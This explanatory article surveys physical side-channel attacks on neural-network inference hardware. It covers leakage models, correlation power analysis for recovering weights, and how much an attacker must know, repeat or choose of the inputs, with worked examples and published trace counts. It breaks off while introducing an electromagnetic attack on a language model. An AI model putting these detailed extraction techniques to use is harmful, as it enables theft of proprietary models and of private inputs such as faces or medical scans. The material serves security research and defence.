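# Side-channel attacks on neural network inference: when attackers need chosen or repeated inputs

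## What leaks during inference, and five degrees of access to the inputs

A side-channel attack extracts secrets from a computing device by measuring by-products of its work, such as its power use, electromagnetic field, running time, and the memory addresses it accesses. Cryptographers developed these attacks in the 1990s, mainly to recover secret keys from smart cards. Since 2018, researchers have applied them to neural networks. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) surveys the early results on microcontrollers and on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

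The usual target is a trained network inside a product. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies increasingly put their models in smart cameras, drones and vehicles. No interface on these devices exposes the model, but the hardware is in the hands of users whom the company has no particular reason to trust. What an attacker who holds the device can learn depends heavily on the data that pass through the network during the measurements, and on whether the attacker can see, replay or choose those data.

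### What a network computes

Inference means running a trained network on new data. The network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron does the same small calculation. It multiplies every input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function $\phi$:

$$y = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training fixes the weights and biases, which stay the same from one inference to the next. Each layer's outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. The most common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

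In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer, the standard building block for images, instead slides small grids of weights called kernels, often three by three, across the image and applies the same weights at each position. One inference therefore multiplies each kernel weight by many different input values. *Kraken* (2026), an electromagnetic attack on graphics processors, exploits this property.

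Hardware rarely computes the whole sum in one go. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, describe a typical arrangement, the processing element, which contains a multiplier, an adder and a register (a small store for one number). In each clock cycle the element multiplies one weight by one input, adds the product to the number in the register and writes the result back. That running total is the partial sum:

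$$z_i = z_{i-1} + w_i x_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Most attacks on weights target the partial sums or the individual products, because these combine secret weights with values the attacker may know.

### One neuron, four channels

Take a neuron with weights 3, 2 and 5 and a bias of −25, and give it the inputs 2, 5 and 1.

| Step | Product | Partial sum | In binary | Bits set to 1 | Bits flipped in the register |
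|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 00110 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 16 | 10000 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 21 | 10101 | 3 | 2 |

Flipping a bit takes energy, so the power consumption at each step depends on the numbers. Suppose only the first input changes, from 2 to 5. The first partial sum is now 15, or 01111, so the register flips four bits instead of two. An instrument on the power line would measure a slightly higher peak at that instant. The height of the peak depends on both the weight and the input, which is the basis for recovering either one.

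To turn the idea into a prediction, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that says how strong the signal should be for given data. Two are standard. The Hamming-weight model takes the signal to be proportional to the number of bits set to 1, and the Hamming-distance model takes it to be proportional to the number of bits that flip between one value and the next:

$$L_i = \mathrm{HW}(z_i) \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_i = \mathrm{HW}(z_{i-1} \oplus z_i)$$

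The operation $\oplus$ marks the places where two binary numbers differ. The two models give the same result when a register starts from zero, so Brosch and colleagues use the Hamming weight for the first step and the Hamming distance for all later ones.

The choice of leakage model affects which weights an attacker can tell apart. If the first weight in the example were 6 rather than 3, every input would produce a first partial sum twice as large. Doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place and leaves the count of 1s unchanged, so an attacker cannot distinguish 3 from 6 by the Hamming weight of that sum, however many inputs they try. In *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note this kind of ambiguity and report that modelling the update of a partial sum by its Hamming distance can give better results.

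Many networks store numbers in floating-point format, with separate bits for the sign, exponent and fraction. For these numbers, the leakage models count the bits set to 1 in the stored pattern. For example, the weight of 1.43 targeted in an experiment in *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) is stored as a 32-bit pattern with 19 bits set to 1.

A real power trace, meaning one recording during one inference, contains much besides the number of interest. Brosch and colleagues split the total into four parts:

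$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{data}} + P_{\text{op}} + P_{\text{const}} + P_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $P_{\text{data}}$ depends on the numbers being processed, $P_{\text{op}}$ depends on the kind of operation, and $P_{\text{const}}$ is a steady background. Some of $P_{\text{data}}$ is also noise to an attacker targeting one processing element, because an accelerator runs many elements at once, each on a different neuron, and the power line carries the sum of their signals. In the same group's simulations, which left out measurement noise, the signal-to-noise ratio of one element (the variance of its own signal divided by the variance of everything else) approached zero once more than 16 elements ran in parallel.

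The same switching also produces electromagnetic emissions. Moving charges create magnetic fields, which the attacker picks up with an antenna and analyses with the same leakage models. The practical advantage is that the attacker can place a small probe over one part of the chip to exclude some of the neighbouring activity.

Computation time depends on the data only on some devices. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) describes an attack on microcontrollers where, as Méndez Real and Salvador explain, the duration of a floating-point multiplication varied with the fraction bits of the two numbers. Some software also skips multiplications by zero, so it would finish the example neuron early if the second input were 0. Accelerators that run many operations in parallel hide the timing of individual multiplications, so timing attacks are hard to use on them.

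Memory traffic can leak information too, even when the data in memory are encrypted. With the original inputs, the neuron reaches 21 − 25 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0. With the first input raised to 5, it reaches 30 − 25 = 5. Some accelerators save work by not storing zeros, so an observer who sees only which addresses the chip writes to can tell the two cases apart.

### Three different secrets

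Horváth and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is after: the architecture, the parameters or the inputs.

A network's architecture consists of the number and types of its layers, its kernel sizes and its activation functions. It is valuable as intellectual property and is often a step towards recovering the weights, since every weight-recovery attack in the survey either extracts the architecture first or assumes it is known. Different types of layers draw power in recognisably different patterns, so an attacker can tell them apart without knowing each number in the calculation.

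An attacker who recovers the weights can copy the network. The main method, correlation power analysis (CPA), tests candidate values for a weight by comparing the leakage predicted for each one with many traces. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered all layers of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device, and past results mostly concern a few weights in the first layers.

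The inputs may be the most sensitive of the three, for instance when they are medical scans or faces on a security camera. An eavesdropper who taps the cable may not learn anything if the data stay encrypted until inference, but the chip has to compute on the decrypted values. A camera will almost never record exactly the same frame twice, so the attacker typically has only one trace per input. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) showed that one trace can be enough to recover an input if the attacker already knows the network.

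Recovering weights and recovering inputs are the same problem with the roles exchanged. The leaking quantity is a product of a weight and an input, so an attacker who knows one factor can test guesses about the other. An attacker who knows neither cannot predict the leakage for a candidate value, at least not directly, as CPA does. Stealing weights therefore usually requires some knowledge of the inputs, and stealing inputs usually requires the weights or a substitute for them, unless a rough outline of the input is enough.

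### Five degrees of access to the inputs

Authors describe input access in inconsistent terms, so it helps to fix five.

- An *unknown input* is one that the attacker neither sees nor selects. The device goes about its normal business while the attacker measures.
- A *known input* is one whose values the attacker learns but need not select. The values have to be the exact numbers that enter the network, and a photograph of the same scene taken with another camera would not do.
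- A *repeated input* runs through the network many times unchanged, so that the attacker can average the traces and reduce random noise.
- A *chosen input* has values that the attacker sets before the measurements begin.
- An *adaptively chosen input* is a chosen input that depends on the result of earlier measurements. The attacker has to analyse each result before sending the next input.

The five degrees of access do not form a simple ranking, because repeating an input and knowing its values are separate abilities. In a hypothetical example, a device receives encrypted images, decrypts them on the chip and does not check for duplicates. An attacker could record one encrypted message and send it a thousand times. The average of the thousand traces would contain very little noise, but the attacker would still not know which numbers went into the first multiplication. The threat model of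 Horváth and colleagues has no category for this case. Conversely, someone who taps an unencrypted line between a sensor and a processor knows every frame exactly but never sees the same one twice. An attacker who can set the inputs normally has both abilities, because they can set the same values again.

The term "passive" doesn't reliably indicate how much access an attacker has to the inputs, because papers use it differently. Méndez Real and Salvador count an attacker who feeds the network arbitrary images as passive, because querying a device is a normal and authorised use. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) reserve the term for an eavesdropper who only measures the accelerator's power consumption while it processes somebody else's picture.

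Profiling is separate from input access. It means learning beforehand how a device leaks, using a copy that the attacker controls. The attacker still needs known inputs on the target, as the experiment by Fillo and colleagues illustrates. They built statistical templates of the leakage from 50,000 traces recorded with known weights, then recovered every bit of one unknown first-layer weight with a 99% success rate at 171 traces. For each of those 171 inferences, they set the input multiplied by the target weight to a new random value and held the other six inputs at 0.5. They also profiled and attacked the same physical board, reprogrammed in between, which makes the attack easier than profiling on a separate copy would.

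### A first map of the published attacks

The survey by Horváth and colleagues, presented in August 2024, lists what the attacker is assumed to know in each attack. All eleven entries that recover weights assume that the attacker knows the input values. Of the twelve entries that recover only the architecture, seven assume known inputs and five do not. In attacks that recover the inputs themselves, the attacker does not already know them, so the assumptions concern the size of the input, the architecture and sometimes the weights.

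The count of eleven out of eleven describes what researchers assumed and does not prove that the assumption was necessary. The survey also covers only power, emission and timing, and it notes that work on extraction had so far looked only at fairly simple network types, not at the transformers behind language models.

This survey also uses "known" for attacks with different input requirements. Batina and colleagues say their attack needs only knowledge of some inputs and outputs. The survey puts the attack by Maji and colleagues under the same heading, although Méndez Real and Salvador describe it as finding weights with inputs crafted to bring a neuron to the point where its output switches from zero. Méndez Real and Salvador themselves list both attacks under "control on inputs". Part of the confusion probably comes from laboratory practice, because a researcher with a test board can always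 choose the inputs and usually does, whether or not the method requires it.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a later survey, provides a partial check on this pattern. It concentrates on papers from 2020 to 2025 and includes caches and memory traffic. The pattern holds, though the survey uses terms more loosely. It describes statistical power analysis as needing "controlled, known inputs" to recover weights, and it describes the attacker as able to supply chosen inputs in the same work where Horváth and colleagues say the attacker knows the inputs.

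In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh attacked an accelerator that does not store zeros. They used a binary search to find the input at which an output switched between zero and non-zero, which gave them the ratio of a weight to its bias. This attack needs adaptively chosen inputs because each input depends on the result of the previous one.

The table below gives the lowest degree of input access at which published attacks have reached each goal. Repetition is not the minimum for any goal, because averaging reduces noise in the signal but does not supply the values needed to interpret it.

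| Goal of the attack | Minimum access to the target's inputs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Unknown | Reference patterns from common networks |
| The inputs themselves | Unknown | For exact values, the weights or earlier profiling; for a rough outline, less |
| Weights, through power or emission | Known, with values that vary | The architecture |
| Ratio of weight to bias, through memory traffic | Adaptively chosen | A view of memory addresses on a chip that skips zeros |

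## Correlation power analysis: why it needs inputs that are known and vary

Correlation power analysis (CPA) comes from cryptography. Méndez Real and Salvador explain that Brier and colleagues introduced it as a special case of differential power analysis, the family of attacks that recover a secret by comparing many measurements with predictions. Against a cipher, the attacker guesses a small piece of the key, such as one byte, while the device encrypts messages the attacker knows. Against a neural network, a weight replaces the key byte and the network's input replaces the message.

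### The procedure

The attack on a single weight has four steps.

1. The attacker records one trace for each of $N$ inputs and keeps a list of which input belongs to which trace.
2. For every candidate $w$, the attacker multiplies $w$ by each input $x_j$ and applies the leakage model to the product. This gives a list of predictions, for example $h_{w,j} = \mathrm{HW}(w x_j)$.
3. The attacker calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient between the predictions and the measured signal $t_j$:

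$$r_w = \frac{\sum_j (h_{w,j} - \bar h_w)(t_j - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_{w,j} - \bar h_w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}}$$

4. The attacker keeps the candidate with the largest correlation, usually ignoring its sign.

The coefficient lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. The bars mark averages, so the formula uses only deviations from the average. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how many millivolts one bit adds or how high the steady background is, because both cancel out.

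A trace contains thousands of measurement points, and the attacker repeats the calculation for each one. The right candidate should produce a peak when the chip handles the product.

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the first partial sum in every trace. The second weight is then the only unknown in the register's next update, so the attacker can predict the Hamming distance between the old and new sums for each candidate value. Recovering a kernel of nine 8-bit weights one at a time takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 tests. Guessing all nine together would take 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹.

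*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) extended this to whole networks. After recovering every weight in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs for each trace. Those outputs are the second layer's known inputs, so the attacker can repeat the attack there with the same traces. The method depends on the weights recovered from earlier layers being correct, or nearly so, and on the calculated values still varying between traces, which they may not do in deep layers.

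### An example with five inputs

Suppose a device multiplies each input by a secret weight of 3, and the attacker considers the candidates 2, 3 and 5. The attacker runs five inputs and measures the peak height in each trace. The heights below are invented. Each is ten units per bit set to 1, plus a constant and a little noise.

| Input | Measured peak | Prediction for 2 | Prediction for 3 | Prediction for 5 |
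|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with the peaks | | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The average peak is 31, so the five peaks deviate from it by −10, −8, 9, −2 and 11. The predictions for candidate 3 average 3 and deviate by −1, −1, 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the products gives 38. The two square roots in the formula are 2 and about 19.2, and 38 divided by their product is 0.99.

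The attacker picks 3 as the first weight. The first partial sums must then have been 6, 9, 15, 21 and 27, and the attacker starts the search for the second weight from those numbers.

### What happens when the input never changes

Now suppose the device processes the input 5 in all five traces. Candidate 2 predicts two bits every time, candidate 3 predicts four, and candidate 5 predicts three. Each candidate's predictions are all equal to their average, so their deviations are all zero. The correlation for every candidate is then zero divided by zero, and recording more traces of the same input would not change that.

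Averaging the traces of a fixed input would still give a very accurate peak height, but converting that height into a number of bits requires knowing the scale and background, which CPA lets the attacker ignore. Even an attacker who knew both from profiling couldn't distinguish between candidates that produce the same number of bits.

Two different inputs are hardly better than one, because each candidate then predicts at most two values. If two candidates' predictions both change between the inputs, the two sets of predictions differ only in scale and offset, which don't affect the size of Pearson's coefficient. All such candidates therefore have the same correlation, apart from its sign, and CPA needs at least three distinct inputs to begin ranking them.

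Varied inputs can still fail for particular weights, because the attack needs the predicted leakage to vary. For example, multiplying a weight of 15 by any whole number from 1 to 16 gives a product with exactly four bits set to 1. Under the Hamming-weight model, an attacker who saw only inputs in that range could not calculate a correlation for a candidate weight of 15. Inputs from a wider range remove the problem.

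### Known values are enough

For step 2, the attacker must know which input value produced each trace, not just the set of inputs. If the attacker in the example matched the five peaks to the inputs in reverse order, the correlation of the right candidate would fall from 0.99 to −0.26. The wrong candidates 2 and 5 would reach −0.70 and −0.71, and the attacker would choose 5. Masking is a defence that exploits the attacker's need for known values. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) splits every input into two random parts inside the chip, so the attacker no longer knows the numbers in the calculation.

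The formula does not depend on who selected the inputs. Values that the attacker read from an unencrypted sensor line would work as well as values that the attacker chose, provided they vary as much. Batina and colleagues fed random numbers into their devices and stressed that the attack needs no chosen inputs and makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. Their *SCA Strikes Back* (2022) again describes the method as relying on "known random inputs". Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, assumed an attacker who can enter any data, but their attack also used random numbers.

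Random inputs favour the attacker because they cover the whole range of values evenly, whereas a pixel at the edge of a security camera's picture may show the same wall for hours. An attacker who only observes a product in normal use would probably need more traces than researchers who use random inputs.

### How many traces the attack needs

With few traces, a wrong candidate can have the highest correlation by luck. Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, developed a statistical method for calculating how many samples an attack needs on a given device. *Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, has a section on the question with a rule of thumb. The standard estimate in this literature is

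$$N = 3 + 8\left(\frac{z}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the true correlation of the right candidate, meaning the value it would settle at with unlimited traces, and $z$ sets how certain the attacker wants to be.

The formula follows from how much a measured correlation scatters around its true value. Statisticians use a transformation named after Ronald Fisher, $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which makes the scatter close to a normal distribution with variance $1/(N-3)$. The estimate assumes that a wrong candidate has a true correlation of zero. The gap between the two transformed values then has twice that variance, and the attacker wants the gap to be $z$ standard deviations wide:

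$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = z\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-3}}$$

Solving for $N$ gives the estimate. A common choice is $z = 3.719$, at which a particular wrong candidate overtakes the right one once in 10,000 attacks.

For small correlations the logarithm is close to $2r$, and the estimate simplifies to

$$N \approx \frac{2z^2}{r^2} \approx \frac{28}{r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires about 2,750 traces and a correlation of 0.01 about 277,000, so a correlation ten times weaker requires about a hundred times as many traces.

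The correlation in turn depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the leakage model is exactly right,

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

For weak signals, $r^2$ is almost equal to the SNR, so the attacker needs roughly 28/SNR traces. A correlation of 0.1 means the signal has about one hundredth of the variance of everything else in the trace. If the leakage model is only partly right, $r$ is also multiplied by the correlation between the model and the real leakage, which makes it smaller.

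The SNR also explains why the attack fails with a fixed input. Its numerator is the variance in the leakage that comes from changing the inputs. As the inputs become more alike, this variance shrinks and the attack needs more traces. The required number grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

Two of the estimate's simplifications matter for neural networks. The first is that it compares the right candidate with a single wrong one. If each of 255 wrong candidates has a 1 in 10,000 risk of ranking above the right one, the total risk is as much as 2.5%. A 16-bit floating-point weight can have tens of thousands of candidates, and on average several would rank above the right one. Reducing the total risk for 35,000 candidates to 1% requires a $z$ of about 5 and 80% more traces.

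The other simplification is more serious. Wrong candidates for a weight often predict nearly the same leakage as the right one, because the products are ordinary numbers that resemble each other. Let $c$ be the correlation between the predictions of the right candidate and those of a wrong one. For weak signals, the same reasoning gives

$$N \approx \frac{2z^2}{r^2(1-c)}$$

At $c = 0.9$ the attacker needs ten times as many traces. At $c = 1$ no number of traces is enough, as with the weights 3 and 6 under the Hamming-weight model.

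### Experiments from 2019 to 2024

Researchers first showed that CPA could recover weights on simple microcontrollers, then moved to hardware that does more work in parallel. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on graphics processors on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated attack on 8-bit networks prepared with OpenVINO, a toolkit used mostly with Intel hardware.

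| Work | Target | Inputs | Traces | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | 8-bit microcontroller, floating-point weights | Known, random | 1,000 | Individual weights, to about two decimal places |
| Dubey and colleagues | FPGA, one-bit weights | Known, random | 40,000 to 45,000 | Four one-bit weights at a time |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Two FPGA designs, 8-bit weights | Known, random | 20,000 and 50,000 | 9 of 9 and 6 of 9 |
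| Jap and colleagues | Simulation, 8-bit weights | Known, random | 100,000 (simulated) | 33.5% to 80.7% |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | Known, random | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | Known; chosen for one type of layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 parameters in one layer |

The number of traces rises by a factor of 20,000 from the first row to the Jetson Nano, mostly because the signal is weaker. The 8-bit microcontroller runs one operation at a time, and Batina and colleagues picked it because it gives unusually clean measurements. They needed about twice as many traces on a more modern 32-bit microcontroller.

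The chip that Dubey and colleagues attacked adds up to 1,024 numbers in parallel. They targeted registers that each combine four inputs, so the four one-bit weights had 16 possible combinations. The correct combination crossed their 99.99% confidence threshold after 40,000 to 45,000 traces, which implies a correlation of only about 0.02. The combination with the opposite sign also stood out, as they had expected, and the other 14 showed no correlation. The paper's abstract reports far fewer traces, 200, for attacks on the unprotected design.

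Graphics processors run many threads at once and do not always schedule them at the same moment, so the attacker also has to align the traces. By the simple estimate, 300,000 traces correspond to a correlation of about 0.01, and 20 million to about 0.001.

### Candidates that resemble each other

The trace counts in these experiments often far exceed the simple estimate. Batina and colleagues also attacked a small image-recognition network with 8-bit weights. When they targeted the full product in memory, the right weight had a correlation of about 0.1. The estimate for that correlation is 2,750 traces, but they needed around 50,000. When they targeted the product after its conversion to 8 bits, the correlation was about 0.34 and the estimate about 220 traces, but they needed 10,000. Near-identical candidates are a likely reason, and a $c$ of 0.94 would be enough to explain the first gap.

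Yoshida and colleagues studied the problem in systolic arrays, grids of processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours and together multiply matrices. They targeted two designs, one based on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and the other called a wavefront array. In a simulation with a true weight of 22, the candidates 11, 44 and 88 scored almost as high as the correct value, because each is 22 with its binary digits shifted left or right.

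This ambiguity is worst for the first weight in a sum, when the register starts from zero. From the second weight onwards, the chip adds the product to a number already in the register, and the candidates are easy to tell apart. In the measurements, the first weight, −92, ranked first after about 200 traces, but its correlation stayed close to those of other candidates. The second, −20, was clearly distinguishable in fewer than 100 traces.

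If CPA recovers the first weight incorrectly, it gets the later ones wrong too. In one part of the wavefront array, plain CPA returned 11, 23 and 36 for weights that were actually 22, 46 and 73. Each result is half the true value, rounded down where necessary, so the false partial sums were bit-shifted copies of the true ones and still matched the traces fairly well.

To fix this, Yoshida and colleagues kept several leading candidates for the first weight, followed each one through the remaining steps, and chose the combination with the highest correlation at the end. With four leading candidates, this takes 2,304 tests for three weights, compared with almost 17 million to try every combination. The method recovered all nine weights on the wavefront array.

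For three of the nine weights on the TPU design, the method could not distinguish the true values, −92, −20 and −104, from −23, −5 and −26, each exactly a quarter of the true value. The other two groups of three each contain an odd number, which has no exact half, and this is probably why the method could resolve them. More traces would do little to resolve a group of weights that are all divisible by four. The attacker would instead have to compare the copied network's outputs with the original's, and Yoshida and colleagues knew of no study showing how to confirm individual weights this way.

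However, an approximate weight is often good enough. A network with slightly wrong weights works almost as well as the original, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. In one test, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. They also rebuilt a handwritten-digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The original classified 98.16% of images correctly, and the copy 98.15%.

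### Errors in the leakage model

Knowing the inputs exactly doesn't help much if the attacker's leakage model is wrong. Jap and colleagues isolated this effect by simulating products in which every bit leaks with its own strength. An attacker using the Hamming weight as the leakage model recovered 80.7% of the network's weights when the strengths were nearly equal, but 33.5% when they varied widely.

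They then simulated the recovery of GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. The original's first guess was correct for 62.36% of images. The copy's first guess was correct for 61.36% in the favourable case and 0.10% in the unfavourable one, which is no better than chance.

The collapse was probably caused more by errors in the biases than by errors in the weights. In the unfavourable case, the recovered weights were off by only about one unit on average, while the biases were off by about 26,000. An attacker who had learned the true strength of each bit through profiling recovered only 46.7% of the weights but all of the biases, and the resulting copy scored 59.29%.

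These results come from simulated traces with fixed, fairly low noise. They show how a bad leakage model damages the copy, but not how many traces an attack on a real device would need.

### When choosing inputs helps

*BarraCUDA* describes the only attack in the table that uses chosen inputs. Random inputs were enough to recover the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano, because each partial sum adds one unknown weight. Horvath and colleagues limited the search to values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates for each weight.

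On the Jetson Orin Nano, a single instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to the register. In the first convolutional layer, each partial sum still depended on one weight because the input had only one channel. In a fully connected layer, each sum depended on four weights, so there were 2³², or about 4.3 billion, candidates to test. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result, which brought the number of candidates back to 256. They again needed about 300,000 traces on average.

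Choosing the inputs reduces the computation or the number of traces needed, but the correlation test itself did not require it. An attacker with enough computing power could test all 4.3 billion combinations on random inputs. Horvath and colleagues also suggest recording traces for many more random inputs and keeping only those in which the three unwanted values are zero.

Limited computing power also kept Horvath and colleagues from copying a whole network. Collecting the traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and they argue that the same traces could be used for further layers. Extracting each 16-bit weight took about six more minutes. At that rate, a single machine would need more than eleven years to extract a million weights, and their target, an image classifier called EfficientNet, has several million. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and they considered a full extraction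 beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

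## Repeating the same input: what averaging saves and what it cannot supply

An attacker who can run the same input many times can average the traces to reduce random noise. If noise typically shifts a single measurement by 10 units, it shifts the average of 100 measurements by about 1 unit, because independent errors partly cancel. In general, averaging $m$ traces divides the noise variance by $m$.

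However, some of what obscures a signal is not random. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) describes 4,000 traces of a smart card that encrypted a different random message each time. When the card computed one byte of an intermediate result, the measurements had a standard deviation of about 10.7 units. The lowest bit of that byte shifted the average by only 5 units, so an attacker could learn little about the bit from a single measurement.

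Kocher and colleagues attribute the spread to causes including the data being processed, other activity in the device, interference and inaccurate instruments. Repeating a message would average out whatever changes between runs, but not the effect of the other seven bits in the byte, which are the same every time the card encrypts that message.

### Fewer inputs, but not fewer recordings

The following calculation combines the previous section's estimate, $N \approx 2z^2/r^2$, with the rule for averaging independent noise. It does not come from a published study.

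Let $S$ be the SNR of a single trace. Averaging $m$ traces of the same input leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by $m$, so the SNR rises to $mS$. If the leakage model is exact, the correlation of the right candidate becomes

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{mS}{1+mS}}$$

Each averaged trace now counts as one data point in CPA. The number of distinct inputs the attacker needs, $n$, is therefore

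$$n \approx \frac{2z^2(1+mS)}{mS}$$

Each of those inputs requires $m$ recordings, which gives a total of

$$N = mn \approx 2z^2\left(\frac{1}{S} + m\right)$$

Take a weak signal with $S = 0.0001$, equivalent to a correlation of 0.01, and the usual $z$ of 3.719.

| Repeats of each input | Distinct inputs | Total traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277,000 | 277,000 |
| 10 | 27,700 | 277,000 |
| 100 | 2,790 | 279,000 |
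| 500 | 580 | 290,000 |
| 1,000 | 304 | 304,000 |

With 500 repeats of each input, the attacker needs almost 500 times fewer distinct inputs but 5% more recordings. Averaging the repeats doesn't reduce the number of recordings because CPA already averages. Pearson's formula sums contributions from all the traces, so the noise cancels whether or not the inputs repeat. The term for this noise, $2z^2/S$, is the same for every $m$.

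The other term, $2z^2m$, accounts for the chance that, over a small number of inputs, a wrong candidate's predictions happen to rise and fall with the right one's. Repeating those inputs provides no new evidence against that candidate.

Averaging can still greatly reduce storage and computation. With 500 repeats, the attacker keeps 580 averaged traces instead of 277,000. Testing 256 candidates then takes about 150,000 predictions rather than 71 million.

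Repetition can also make an attack possible when the attacker knows only a few inputs. An attacker with 1,000 known inputs would fall far short of the required 277,000 if they could run each one only once, but running each about 285 times would be enough.

### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate holds as long as $mS$ is well below 1. With 10,000 repeats, where $mS$ equals 1, it gives 55 distinct inputs, while the full formula from the previous section gives 39. Neither figure is very reliable, because a correlation calculated from so few points fluctuates widely. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reports this effect in an attack on a neural network, where both right and wrong weights reached high correlations when there were few traces.

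Averaging also requires the device to perform the same step at the same moment in every repeat. *Side-Channel Aware Fuzzing* (2019), which uses averaged power traces, aligns them with a precise trigger linked to the device's clock. Shuffling, a defence that randomises the order of the multiplications, means that the same moment no longer matches the same step. Slow changes, such as the device warming up, also cause errors, because they can shift all the repeats of one input in the same direction.

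Parallel hardware causes a larger error. While one processing element multiplies the target weight, its neighbours multiply other weights by the same input, and their signals repeat exactly when the input does. Let $a$ be the variance of the neighbours' signals and $e$ the variance of the random noise, both divided by the variance of the target signal. Only $e$ shrinks with averaging, so the numbers become

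$$n \approx 2z^2\left(1 + a + \frac{e}{m}\right), \qquad N \approx 2z^2\big(m(1+a) + e\big)$$

Suppose the neighbours cause only 1% of the unwanted variance in the example above, so that $a = 100$ and $e = 9{,}900$. Without repeats, the attacker still needs 277,000 traces. With 500 repeats, they need about 3,340 distinct inputs and 1.67 million traces, six times as many as without averaging. No number of repeats can reduce the distinct inputs needed below about 2,800, so the attacker with 1,000 known inputs would fail.

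These figures are only a rough guide because they treat the neighbours' signals as independent of the target's. Brosch and colleagues point out that neurons in the same layer share an input, which makes their results statistically dependent. In their simulations, they set the random noise to zero, reasoning that averaging can remove it. The SNR still fell as more elements ran in parallel, so repeating the input cannot recover that loss.

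An inexact leakage model also limits what averaging can achieve. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real leakage, the attacker needs four times as many distinct inputs as with an exact model, at every value of $m$.

### Too few distinct inputs

Some attackers may have only a handful of inputs, for example because they can replay a few recorded messages but can't create new ones. Averaging enough repeats would remove practically all the random noise, but different weights can still produce identical leakage on every available input.

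Suppose the secret weight is 5. The attacker knows that it is a whole number from 1 to 15, knows the input values, and has learned from profiling how to convert a peak's height into a number of bits.

| Available inputs | Bits set to 1 in each product | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 5, 9, 10 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 2, 4 and 3 | 5, 10 |

When the only input is 1, six weights fit the measurement perfectly. A million more traces of that input would leave the same six, whereas a single clean measurement with the input 3 would eliminate half of them. No further input can distinguish the weights 5 and 10 under this leakage model, because 10 is double 5.

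Even without noise, an attacker needs at least four distinct inputs to recover any 16-bit weight from Hamming-weight measurements. The Hamming weight of a 16-bit value is a whole number from 0 to 16, so each measurement has 17 possible results. Three measurements have at most $17^3 = 4{,}913$ combinations of results, too few to distinguish all 65,536 possible weights.

In practice, attackers would need more than four inputs. Most 16-bit values have a Hamming weight close to 8, so a typical measurement provides only about 3 bits of information, which raises the minimum to six inputs. CPA extracts even less from each measurement because it does not use the scale and background.

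The bound applies to the values that the target weight multiplies, not to whole images or messages. In a convolutional layer, one image can supply hundreds of different values for the same kernel weight. A few images might therefore be enough if the attacker can measure the multiplications separately or, as in *Kraken*'s attack with a probe close to the chip, combine several of them in one prediction.

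### Two million traces from a metre away

*Kraken* also includes an experiment that relies heavily on averaging. The experiment targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, running on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The researchers placed a radio antenna 100 cm from the chip, with a sheet of glass in between.

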